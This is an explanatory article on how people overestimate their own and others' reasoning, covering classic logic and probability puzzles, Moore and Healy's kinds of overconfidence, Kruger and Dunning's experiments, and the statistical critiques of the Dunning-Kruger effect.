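# Overconfidence in judging reasoning: how people misjudge their own and other people's logical competence

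## What does it mean to be overconfident about reasoning?

Overconfidence in reasoning means overestimating how well oneself or others have reasoned. For example, a person might be sure of an answer to a logic or probability problem even though it does not follow. Psychologists usually measure overconfidence by giving people short problems with known answers and asking how well they think they did.

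Three judgements about reasoning are easily confused. A person may judge that their own answer to a problem is right, that other people reason well or badly (for instance, by guessing how many would solve the problem), or that someone else's argument holds. A student can wrongly believe her answer is correct and still be right that most of her classmates would miss the question. Jurors and people who rate the answers of AI systems judge arguments, which is a different task from producing them.

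A researcher needs a standard of correct reasoning to call any of these judgements mistaken. Most of the experiments use standards from formal logic and probability theory, though some psychologists and philosophers dispute this choice.

### Validity, the conjunction rule and Bayes' rule

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, even if the premises are in fact false. For example, "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid. Its first premise and its conclusion are false, but if both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. An argument is invalid if there is even one possible situation, real or imagined, in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false.

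The standard for reasoning about uncertain matters comes from probability theory. The conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), says that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone, because every case in which both A and B hold is also a case in which A holds. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave an example using seven-letter words. Every such word that ends in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so no text can contain more of the "-ing" words than of the words with "n" in sixth place. They asked one group how many seven-letter "-ing" words to expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. The median estimate was 13.4 for the "-ing" words and 4.7 for the broader category.

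The conjunction rule is a minimal requirement. Outside random sampling, probability theory only constrains how one person's probability estimates relate to each other. As Tversky and Kahneman pointed out, it does not determine how probable an event is, and two people who know different things may reasonably give different estimates. An experimenter can therefore detect a violation of the rule without knowing the true probability of any event.

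Bayes' rule describes how a piece of evidence E should change the probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. When it reflects how common something is in a population, statisticians call it the base rate. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it at all. Suppose one bag holds only red marbles and another holds red and white in equal numbers. Somebody tosses a coin to pick a bag and draws a red marble. The all-red bag had a 1/2 probability of being picked and always yields red, and 3/4 of all such draws are red. The probability that the marble came from the all-red bag is therefore (1 × 1/2) / (3/4), or 2/3.

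### Five standard problems

Much of this research relies on a small set of puzzles, such as those below, in which a wrong answer springs to mind. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, contrasted these with finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator. No number springs to mind for that task, so people who lack the method will almost certainly notice that they can't do it. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013), in *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, call the answer that springs to mind the intuitive answer, and the one people reach by reasoning past their first thought the deliberative answer. They note that the two very often agree. Researchers build puzzles in which they differ so that a person's answer shows how they reached it.

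The psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces show A, 7, B and 4. The rule to test is that if a card has a vowel on one side, then it has an odd number on the other. Which cards must one turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four? (The cards and the rule come from a test of logical reasoning that Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave to Cornell students.)

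The right answer is A and 4, but people usually choose A and 7, or A alone. Only a vowel paired with an even number can break the rule, and only the A and the 4 could turn out to be such a pair. Turning the 7 doesn't help, because a vowel on its back would fit the rule and a consonant would be irrelevant. The B is irrelevant whatever number is on its back. More than 90 percent of Wason's subjects got the answer wrong, according to the magazine Nautilus. One told him they felt very unhappy about their original choice, then added, "I would still choose the same ones".

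A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. One example is "All mammals breathe air; all whales breathe air; therefore all whales are mammals." This argument is invalid, although all three statements are true and it intuitively seems to hold. If lizards replace whales, both premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. The premises establish only that whales and mammals both breathe air, and two groups can belong to a larger one without either containing the other. Psychologists use the term belief bias for accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable. The bias can also lead people to reject a valid argument because its conclusion is absurd.

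In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? In an account quoted in the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick say that almost everyone they asked was first inclined to answer 10 cents, because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Let the ball cost x cents. Then x + (x + 100) = 110, so 2x = 10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

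Frederick made this the first item of his three-item Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). In another item, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people have to say how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the remaining item, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and people have to say when it covered half the lake. The correct answer is day 47, but the tempting answer is 24. Of the 3,428 people who took the test in Frederick's studies, most of them undergraduates, 17% got all three items right and 33% got none.

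Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes first even to people who end up with the right one. In the margins of the answer sheets he often found 10 cents crossed out beside 5 cents, and never the reverse. People also did much better on a similar problem with awkward numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. No obvious answer comes to mind in that version, so people have to calculate. He also asked respondents what proportion of people would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had answered 10 cents estimated 92%, and those who had answered 5 cents estimated 62%. Both estimates were far too high, so even the people who solved the problem overestimated other people's reasoning, though by less than those who got it wrong.

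In Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That answer violates the conjunction rule, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

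Tversky and Kahneman traced the error to people judging probability by resemblance. When they asked a separate group of 88 students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of various groups, 85% ranked feminist bank tellers below feminists but above bank tellers. That ranking is reasonable as a judgment of resemblance, because Linda does sound more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

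They then used the puzzle to test how people judge arguments. A further 58 students read two arguments and picked the more convincing. According to the first, Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers and some women bank tellers are not feminists. According to the second, she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she seems more like a typical activist than a typical bank teller. Of these students, 65% chose the second argument, which is invalid, even though the first had shown them the conjunction rule.

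People can also neglect base rates when they judge by resemblance. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, someone who guesses a child's future occupation from how well the child fits a stereotype may give too little weight to how common the occupation is. In an invented medical example, a disease affects 1 person in 100, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the people who have the disease and 10% of those who do not. If a person picked at random tests positive, how likely is it that this person has the disease?

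The correct answer is about 8%, although the intuitive answer is 90%. Among 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, 99 also test positive. So only 9 of the 108 people who test positive have the disease, or about 8%. Bayes' rule gives the same result: (0.9 × 0.01) / 0.108 ≈ 0.083. People who answer 90% confuse the probability of a positive test given the disease with the probability of the disease given a positive test.

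### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Overconfidence means believing that one's reasoning is better than it is, so a researcher has to measure both how well people perform and how well they think they perform. High error rates on these puzzles do not show overconfidence by themselves. Wason's unhappy subject was wrong but hardly complacent, and a student who picks the feminist bank teller may consider it a guess.

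In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) searched the psychological literature and found that researchers used "overconfidence" for three different errors. About 64% of the empirical studies concerned overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

Overestimation is believing that one scored higher than one did. A student who thinks he got five of ten questions right, when he got three right, has overestimated his score by two.

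Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher among others than one does. Moore and Healy measure it by taking the lead that a person believes she has over someone else and subtracting the lead that she really has:

overplacement = (believed own score − believed other's score) − (own score − other's score)

Because of the subtraction, a person who thinks she is better than others makes no error if she is better by that much. She can also overplace herself without feeling superior, for example by believing she is average when she is near the bottom.

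Overprecision is being more certain of an answer than its chance of being right warrants. When the answer is a number, overprecise people give ranges that are too narrow. For instance, researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, such 90% ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

To see how the three errors are related, Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, each easy, medium or hard. After each quiz, before learning their results, the students estimated the probability of each of the eleven possible scores, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates. The averages were as follows.

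| Quizzes | Actual score | Believed score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, students overestimated their scores but underestimated how well they had done relative to others. On the easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Moore and Healy explain the reversal by noting that people have limited information about their own scores and even poorer information about other people's. Overprecision did not reverse, and confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of difficulty. The ranges to which students gave about 90% probability (90.5% on average) contained the true score only 73.1% of the time.

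These were tests of knowledge, so the definitions apply to reasoning more safely than the numbers do. Mata and colleagues apply the same three notions to the CRT and suggest why the numbers might differ. Someone who has just resisted answering 10 cents has felt how tempting that answer is and can guess that many others gave in to it, whereas someone who knows a point of grammar has no such clue about whether others know it.

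### Calibration and resolution

In many experiments, people rate their confidence in their answer to each problem, and researchers use two further measures to describe the results. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the proportion of answers that are right. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers she gives with 70% confidence are right. Resolution is how much more confident a person is in right answers than in wrong ones.

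Suppose Ana solves ten reasoning problems and, after each one, estimates the chance that her answer is right. She gets six right. Her confidence averages 93% on those six and 85.5% on the four she got wrong, so her overall average is (6 × 93 + 4 × 85.5) / 10 = 90%. Her accuracy is only 60%, so her calibration is off by 30 percentage points. Her resolution is 93 − 85.5 = 7.5 points. She is a little less sure when she is wrong, but knowing her confidence only slightly helps in finding the four errors.

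A person can have good calibration and poor resolution, or the reverse. If Ana took 30 points off every figure, her average confidence would match her accuracy exactly, but her resolution would still be 7.5 points. Ben, who also gets six right and says "60%" every time, has perfect calibration but no resolution, because his figures don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Moore and Healy's students came closer to the opposite case. Their ranges were too narrow, but the ranges they gave for their own scores just after a quiz tended to be wider when their estimates were less accurate (a correlation of .54).

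Whether Ana is overconfident in the other senses depends on what else she believes. Her ten confidence figures add up to nine expected right answers. If she also says "nine" when asked for her total, she overestimates her score of six by three. She could instead say "six", which would be correct even though she was too sure of her answers when she judged them one by one. That would be inconsistent, but Moore and Healy note earlier findings that people show less overconfidence when they estimate how many answers they got right than when they attach a probability to each.

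Now suppose she believes that she and the others all averaged nine right. If the others in fact averaged six, as she did, her overplacement is (9 − 9) − (6 − 6) = 0, because she overestimates everyone's score but judges her own rank accurately. If the others in fact averaged eight, her overplacement is (9 − 9) − (6 − 8) = 2.

Ana's 30-point gap could also be either overestimation or overprecision. Moore and Healy object that confidence in single answers cannot separate the two, because a person who is too sure that an answer is right both overestimates her performance and is too certain of it. Their example comes from a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone and how likely they were, from 50% to 100%, to have answered correctly. With two options, nobody can be too sure of having picked the wrong one, because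 that would mean being too sure that the other is right. About 74% of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy counted measured confidence this way. Their own experiment avoided the problem by asking about the score on a whole quiz, where a student can be far too certain of having done badly.

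## How far do people overestimate their own reasoning?

In four experiments with quite different reasoning tasks, the average participant believed they had answered about two thirds of the problems correctly. The true figure ranged from about two thirds down to one quarter.

Kruger and Dunning ran two of the four experiments, both with students at Cornell University. In each, the lowest-scoring students overestimated themselves the most, a pattern now popularly known as the Dunning-Kruger effect.

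### Law-school admission questions

In one experiment, Kruger and Dunning gave 45 students from an introductory psychology course a 20-question test of logical reasoning. The questions came from a preparation guide for the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. Kruger and Dunning had already found that students overrate their ability to tell which jokes are funny, but humor is partly a matter of taste, while logic questions have definite right answers.

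After the test, each student estimated how their general reasoning ability ranked among their classmates, how their test score ranked, and how many questions they had answered correctly. They gave the ranks as percentiles, with 0 for the very bottom, 50 for exactly average and 99 for the very top.

On average, the students placed their reasoning ability at the 66th percentile and their test score at the 61st. The true average had to be 50, so the class as a whole ranked itself too high. But it hardly overestimated the number of questions it got right: the students' average guess was 13.3 and the actual average was 12.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

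*Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), a replication of an earlier experiment on how people rank themselves, supports one explanation for this combination, which is that people who do well in absolute terms infer that they are above average and neglect how well their competitors did. A Cornell student who correctly believed she had 13 questions right may have thought this was a good score without considering that her classmates also averaged about 13.

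The class average was accurate even though the weakest and strongest students made large errors in opposite directions. Kruger and Dunning divided the class into quarters by test score. The 11 students in the bottom quarter got 9.6 questions right on average but believed they had got 14.2, almost 50% too many. Their scores fell at the 12th percentile, but they placed their scores at the 62nd and their general reasoning ability at the 68th. The 13 students in the top quarter underestimated themselves. They got 16.9 right on average but believed they had got 14.0, and they placed their scores at the 68th percentile instead of the 86th. These averages imply that the 21 students in between got about 12 right and believed they had got about 12.

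The best and worst reasoners in the class gave almost the same estimates of their scores. Across all 45 students, the correlations between estimated and actual scores ranged from .05 to .19, and none differed significantly from zero.

People who rank themselves too high may be wrong about themselves or about other people. Kruger and Dunning asked participants how many questions they had answered correctly, partly to separate these possibilities. The lowest scorers overestimated this number too, so they were at least wrong about themselves. The highest scorers, according to Kruger and Dunning, were mainly wrong about others, because they assumed that their classmates had also found the right answers (false consensus). In a separate experiment on grammar, top students ranked themselves higher after grading some classmates' tests. On the LSAT questions, however, the top students also underestimated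 their own scores by almost three points, so they may have misjudged themselves as well. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Card problems and ten minutes of training

Kruger and Dunning's other logic test had ten problems like Wason's selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. On this test, the 140 students from a human development course overestimated, on average, their score as well as their rank. They thought they had solved 6.6 problems but had solved 4.9.

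On average, the 37 students in the bottom quarter believed they had solved 5.5 problems but had solved only 0.3, so at least two thirds of them had solved none. They placed their scores at the 53rd percentile, when the true figure was the 13th.

The gap is so wide partly because of how the test works. All ten problems have the same form, so a student who misunderstands what could break a rule will probably repeat that mistake and get nearly all of them wrong. A student with no right answers also cannot underestimate her score, and the 28 students in the top group, who all solved every problem, could not overestimate theirs.

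Kruger and Dunning then tested whether teaching people the method would change how they judged the answers they had already given. They gave a random half of the students a short packet that explained how to test rules of this kind. The other half spent the same ten minutes or so on an unrelated task. All the students then went back through their own tests, marked each answer as right or wrong, and estimated their scores and ranks again. Their actual scores could not change, so any change in their estimates had to come from judging the same answers differently.

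The results for the students who had scored lowest were as follows.

| | Trained (19 students) | Untrained (18 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Believed number right, before | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Believed number right, after | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Believed percentile of test score, before | 51 | 55 |
| Believed percentile of test score, after | 32 | about 55 |
| Own answers correctly marked as right or wrong, out of 10 | 9.3 | 3.5 |

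The trained students no longer overestimated their scores by a statistically significant amount. They still ranked themselves too high among their classmates, perhaps because the packet covered the problems but not how their classmates had done. When the untrained students judged which of their ten answers were right, they were correct about only 3.5 on average, worse than if they had tossed a coin, because they approved wrong answers that looked right to them. Training also made the top scorers more confident, raising their estimates of their test score percentile from the 78th to the 87th. Kruger and Dunning suggest that the packet had shown them their method was right.

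Kruger and Dunning treat the ability to mark one's own answers as a separate skill, and they argue from a statistical analysis that the training made self-estimates more accurate by improving this skill. For students with almost no right answers, however, marking accuracy and estimated score are nearly the same measure. If a student gets all ten answers wrong but marks six as right, she has marked four correctly and will presumably estimate her score at six. The averages fit this pattern, since the untrained students' final estimate of 6.3 implies about 3.7 correctly marked answers, close to the actual 3.5. The analysis is more informative about students' estimates of their rank, because marking one's own answers does not determine how one compares with others. Students who marked their answers more accurately also gave less inflated estimates of their rank.

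Because participants were randomly assigned, the training itself very likely lowered the estimates. Brief training can also help people check other people's reasoning. In *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, participants who had a short training in deductive logic began to reject invalid arguments that looked valid.

### The dual-burden argument

Kruger and Dunning explain their results by saying that people who lack a skill suffer a dual burden. The argument has five steps:

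1. To solve a reasoning problem, a person needs to know a rule or method. To solve a card problem, for instance, she has to know that only a card that could break the rule is worth turning.
2. To check whether an answer is right, she needs the same knowledge.
3. If she lacks it, she will make mistakes and also fail to notice them.
4. People usually choose the answer that seems best to them. Someone who doesn't notice a mistake will therefore assume that she has done well.
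5. So the people who know least will overestimate their performance the most.

Ehrlinger et al. (2008), in a later paper that Kruger and Dunning co-wrote, call the combination in the third step a "double curse".

A student may think that testing a rule means looking for cases that fit it. If the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other, she turns over the A and the 7. When she checks her answer, she relies on the same mistaken idea, so the 7 looks right again. More time or care won't help her unless she comes to doubt that idea.

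Kruger and Dunning think this claim holds only in domains where performing well depends mostly on knowing the rules, such as logic and grammar. They don't think it holds where performance also depends on something else, such as physical skill. A golfer who hits a bad drive can still know what a good one looks like and recognize that his own was bad.

To overestimate themselves, people have to know enough to think they can produce an answer. Few people believe they can translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. In such cases, Kruger and Dunning say, people who misjudge their rank tend to put themselves too low. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, confirmed a related pattern with 756 American online workers, who rated themselves above average at easy abilities and below average at difficult ones. Reasoning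 puzzles like the card problems are difficult but don't feel difficult, because almost everybody can think of an answer.

Kruger and Dunning do not claim that the dual burden is the only reason people think too well of themselves. Across their experiments, students in the bottom quarter overestimated their rank by 50 percentile points on average, and the rest by just over 6. They acknowledge that their argument does not explain the smaller figure, and mention other possible causes, including a wish to think well of oneself and a tendency to ignore how good other people are.

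The second step is the most open to doubt, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Anyone who can add can discover that 10 cents is the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, so most adults who give that answer surely know enough to reject it. If they are still confident, they must have checked carelessly or not at all. The dual burden would then explain at most part of their overconfidence.

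*Skill and self-knowledge* directly challenges the dual-burden account. The researchers tested the account with matrix reasoning, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern, and used newer methods for measuring how well people judge their own performance. In the paper's subtitle, they call the result an "empirical refutation" of the account. Much of this dispute concerns regression to the mean, a statistical effect that can make low scorers look overconfident even if they are no worse than others at judging themselves.

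### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Later researchers used problems like those in Frederick's CRT to see whether low scorers overestimate themselves even when the answers are easy to check. Pennycook and colleagues (2017) recruited 183 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked them to solve eight such problems and then estimate how many they had got right. They avoided Frederick's original three problems because other researchers had already used them so often on that site. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2021) build on this experiment in *Dunning-Kruger Effect*.

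The participants solved 3.88 problems on average and believed they had solved 5.59. Those who solved two or fewer averaged 1.42 and believed they had solved 4.78, more than three times as many. The overestimation shrank as scores rose, and people who solved seven or eight problems slightly underestimated themselves. The 22 people who solved exactly seven put their scores at 6.36 on average, so this underestimation isn't only due to the maximum score of eight. The results were almost the same in a second experiment, where 341 people solved 3.85 problems on average and believed they had solved 5.62.

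Pennycook and colleagues also used a standard questionnaire that asks people how good they are at careful thinking and how much they enjoy it. In the first experiment, its results correlated .31 with people's estimates of their scores and .25 with their actual scores, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. People's descriptions of themselves as careful thinkers may therefore reflect their confidence as much as their skill.

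Coutinho and colleagues gave seven of these problems to 169 women studying at Zayed University in Abu Dhabi. One asks what place you are in if you pass the person in second place in a race. The answer is second, although many people say first. On average, the students solved 1.78 problems but believed they had solved 4.85.

| Group | Students | Problems solved | Believed solved |
|---|---|---|---|
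| Lowest | 70 | 0.56 | 4.81 |
| Second | 50 | 2.00 | 4.94 |
| Third | 37 | 3.00 | 4.68 |
| Highest | 12 | 4.25 | 5.25 |

All four groups of students overestimated their scores, including the highest-scoring group. Everyone estimated about five right answers, so the students who had solved the fewest problems overestimated the most. Such results don't show that poor reasoners are more confident than good ones.

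Coutinho and colleagues also compared the tempting wrong answers that problems are designed to provoke, such as "first" in the race problem, with other wrong answers. In the lowest-scoring group, each additional tempting error was associated with 0.91 more points of overestimation, and each additional error of another kind with 0.66. Much of this is expected, because every error lowers the true score by a point and so increases overestimation if the estimate stays the same. But the difference between the two figures suggests that low scorers count tempting wrong answers as right more often than other wrong answers.

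### Comparing the four experiments

The tests had different numbers of problems, so it helps to convert the scores into percentages.

| Experiment | Right, all participants | Believed right, all participants | Right, lowest group | Believed right, lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruger and Dunning, LSAT questions | 65% | 67% | 48% | 71% |
| Kruger and Dunning, card problems | 49% | 66% | 3% | 55% |
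| Pennycook and colleagues, first CRT experiment | 49% | 70% | 18% | 60% |
| Coutinho and colleagues, CRT | 25% | 69% | 8% | 69% |

People's estimates of their scores varied much less than the scores themselves. Overestimation for all participants ranged from 2 to 44 percentage points, mainly because some tests were harder for the people who took them. Moore and Healy found a similar pattern with trivia quizzes. Four experiments with different problems and participants cannot establish a general rule, but they make it doubtful that people overestimate their reasoning by any single amount.

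The percentages also depend on which problems the researchers chose. The card problems and the CRT both have tempting wrong answers. The same people might judge themselves quite accurately on problems where the first answer that comes to mind is usually right. The LSAT questions were not designed to provoke one particular error, and the class as a whole estimated its score on them almost perfectly.

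### Who took the tests

The most striking figures come from small groups. The claim that the lowest scorers on the LSAT questions placed themselves at the 62nd percentile rests on 11 students from one course. The training result comes from comparing 19 students with 18. Kruger and Dunning's participants received course credit for taking part but no payment for accurate estimates, which Moore and Healy later offered theirs.

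The students were also not poor reasoners by ordinary standards. Kruger and Dunning call the bottom quarter "incompetent", but explain in a footnote that they only mean less competent than their peers. The bottom quarter on the LSAT questions were Cornell undergraduates who answered almost half of a difficult test correctly. These results don't show how people with much weaker reasoning skills would judge themselves.

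Coutinho and colleagues' sample was larger, but it consisted entirely of women, nearly all of them psychology students and 92% of them from the United Arab Emirates. Their seven-problem test was also unreliable. Its Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of whether the items on a test measure the same thing, was only 0.36. The maximum is 1, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. Some students therefore probably ended up in the lowest group through bad luck. The online samples of Pennycook and colleagues are less open to these objections, and a later replication of Kruger and Dunning's work had about 4,000 participants in each of two experiments.

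Recent studies have found similar errors in other groups, but on tasks other than reasoning problems. In *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group*, Güner Gültekin and Akıncı (2025) asked 414 students in Istanbul to guess their instructor's favorite songs. The students overestimated both their success and their rank. In a German survey, *Do opinion leaders know more?*, 2,022 people judged nine statements about agriculture, and about 70% believed they had got more right than half of the population. Neither task requires a logical method, so these results cannot show whether people who lack one fail to notice their mistakes.

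## Is the pattern real or a product of the statistics?

The familiar chart of the Dunning-Kruger effect sorts people into quarters by test score and plots two lines. The line for how each quarter actually ranked rises steeply, while the line for how each quarter thought it ranked is nearly flat, so the gap between them is widest for the lowest scorers. The same chart appears when everyone has equal self-knowledge, so it doesn't prove that poor performers know themselves worst, though many readers take it as proof.

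### An invented class

In a hypothetical large class, students take a reasoning test and then guess their percentile rank. Their guesses average 62, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds lie between 42 and 82. The correlation between guessed and true ranks is only 0.2. Low and high scorers are equally bad at guessing, in that the same rule links guess to rank for everyone, with the same random scatter.

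True percentile ranks run evenly from 0 to 100, so they average 50 and have a standard deviation of about 28.9. The average guess of students at a given rank is therefore

average guess = 62 + 0.2 × (20 / 28.9) × (true rank − 50)

which is about 62 + 0.14 × (true rank − 50).

| Quarter | Average true rank | Average guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 56.8 | +44.3 |
| Second | 37.5 | 60.3 | +22.8 |
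| Third | 62.5 | 63.7 | +1.2 |
| Top | 87.5 | 67.2 | −20.3 |

The bottom quarter overestimates its rank by about 44 points and the top quarter underestimates its rank by about 20. Kruger and Dunning's figures for the LSAT questions were 50 and 18.

Regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect together produce this result. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people who are extreme on one measure to be less extreme, on average, on any other measure that correlates imperfectly with it. If the guesses had averaged 50, regression alone would have made the bottom quarter guess 32 points too high and the top quarter 32 points too low. The better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rank themselves above the middle, adds 12 points to every guess, which makes the error at the bottom larger and the error at the top smaller.

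These students still know little about how they compare with each other, and as a group they overrate themselves. But the low scorers are no worse at judging themselves than the high scorers. The critics dispute the claim that low scorers are worse at this.

### Luck and unreliable tests

According to *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), Krueger and Mueller proposed this explanation in 2002 and added that the tests themselves create part of the regression. On any short test, some people score below their usual level because they happen to get questions that don't suit them. If they don't realize this, their estimates reflect their usual level and look too high. When Krueger and Mueller corrected two datasets for the unreliability of the tests, much of the overestimation by low scorers and underestimation by high scorers disappeared. Kruger and Dunning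 reanalyzed their original data and replied that regression could not adequately explain the pattern.

Ehrlinger and colleagues then tried the correction on a real exam. Just after finishing it, 124 psychology students estimated their scores out of 40. The average student scored 28.5 and guessed 32.0, while the bottom quarter scored 22.2 and guessed 30.4. The students took another exam five weeks later, and their scores on the two exams correlated .50. Ehrlinger and colleagues used this figure as the exam's reliability in a standard formula:

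corrected slope = observed slope / reliability

The slope here is how much the average estimate rises for each extra point scored. Dividing by .50 doubles it, but judging by the group averages, this only raised it from about 0.2 to about 0.4, which is still very shallow. Overestimation at the bottom fell from 8.4 points to 7.2, and underestimation at the top fell from 1.7 points to 0.2.

Ehrlinger and colleagues also studied a college debate tournament where the debaters didn't learn their results until after six rounds. The bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The judges' scores were quite reliable (.85), so correcting for unreliability made almost no difference to how much these debaters overestimated their scores.

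The corrected exam figures describe a student whose usual level is about 22 points. Many of the students who scored 22 were probably better than that and had a bad day. With a reliability of .50, the bottom quarter should score about 25 on a comparable exam, and the top quarter, who scored 34.8, should score about 32. Compared with those levels, the bottom quarter's guesses were about 5 points too high and the top quarter's about 1 point too high. The difference between the two groups' errors shrinks from about ten points to four. This rough calculation may overcorrect, because the two exams presumably covered different material and students may have prepared better for one of them.

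Feld, Sauermann and de Grip reached a similar result with economics students who predicted their exam grades. They used each student's performance elsewhere to separate skill from luck on the exam. After this correction, the less skilled students were still more overconfident, but the relationship was much weaker.

### Easy and hard tests

In 2006, Burson, Larrick and Klayman argued that the pattern depends on how difficult the task seems. They gave people trivia questions and word games that were meant to feel either easy or hard. After an easy task, people of all skill levels thought they had beaten most others, so the best performers looked accurate and the worst looked very overconfident. After a hard task, everybody thought they had done badly, so the worst performers looked accurate and the best greatly underestimated their rank.

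Ehrlinger and colleagues replied that the lowest scorers ranked themselves too high even though Kruger and Dunning's tests were hard, with participants getting only about half to two thirds of the answers right. This reply is weak for reasoning problems, because Burson and colleagues' argument concerns how hard a task feels, and people can fail nearly every card problem without finding them hard. Ehrlinger and colleagues also gave a better reply, which is that Burson and colleagues' argument explains errors about rank, but low scorers also overestimate how many questions they got right, an estimate that requires no comparison with anyone.

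Moore and Healy's theory covers both kinds of error. They assume that someone who has just finished a test combines the score she expected beforehand with her impression of how it went:

estimated score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less trustworthy. Her only new evidence about other people's scores is how the test went for her. This is even weaker evidence about their scores than about her own, so she gives her earlier expectation more weight when she estimates theirs.

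Suppose she expected everyone to get 5 out of 10. She uses a weight of 0.25 for her own score and 0.5 for other people's, and her impression of her own score happens to be exactly right.

| Test | Everyone's actual score | Her estimate for herself | Her estimate for others | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Easy | 9 | 8 | 7 | −1 | +1 |

She isn't trying to flatter herself, and her estimates are reasonable given what she knows. They still produce the reversal that Moore and Healy found with trivia quizzes.

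*Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) treats the Dunning-Kruger effect as a possible result of differences in task difficulty. People overestimate their scores on hard tests, and the same test is harder for weak performers than for strong ones, so low scorers would overestimate their scores.

But this theory also implies that people who do badly should usually think that others did better, yet Kruger and Dunning's lowest scorers thought they were above average. Before they started, they may have expected to beat their classmates, which the theory allows. They may also have misjudged how well they did. Moore and Healy assume that people's impressions of their own performance are right on average, which is doubtful for problems with tempting wrong answers. A student who turns over the wrong cards and feels sure of them greatly overestimates how well they did.

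### Random data

Other critics, the mathematician Eric Gaze and his colleagues, produced the chart from random data for 1,154 imaginary people, as Gaze describes in Fortune (2023). If guesses of rank are random numbers from 0 to 100, the guesses in every quarter average about 50. The true ranks in the bottom quarter average 12.5, so people in that quarter overestimate their rank by about 37.5 points on average.

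The geologist Ed Nuhfer and his colleagues had made a similar argument with simulations in Excel. According to McGill University, the psychologist Patrick McKnight had taught the Dunning-Kruger effect to his students as fact, but changed his mind after reproducing Nuhfer's results in other software.

The blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) concludes that the pattern comes from "autocorrelation" and has nothing to do with human psychology. Overestimation is a person's guess minus her score, so plotting it against the score puts the score on both axes, once with a minus sign. Even if guesses and scores are unrelated, lower scores will tend to go with greater overestimation. If they also have equal variance, the correlation between overestimation and score will be about −0.71.

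The simulations show only that low scorers need not be worse at judging themselves than high scorers. They don't show that the pattern is purely a product of the statistics, because they assume that people's guesses are unrelated to their scores. People who guessed that way would have no self-knowledge, which would be a striking psychological fact. If everyone knew their own score, overestimation would be zero in every quarter and the pattern would vanish, even though the score would still be on both axes.

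Averages can also hide how individuals judge themselves. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023), another printing of Gaze's article, reports that nearly 80% of unskilled students in one study judged themselves fairly well. The significance of that figure depends on how large an error still counts as "fairly well". Nuhfer himself accepts one difference, telling McGill University that experts misjudge themselves too, but over a narrower range than novices.

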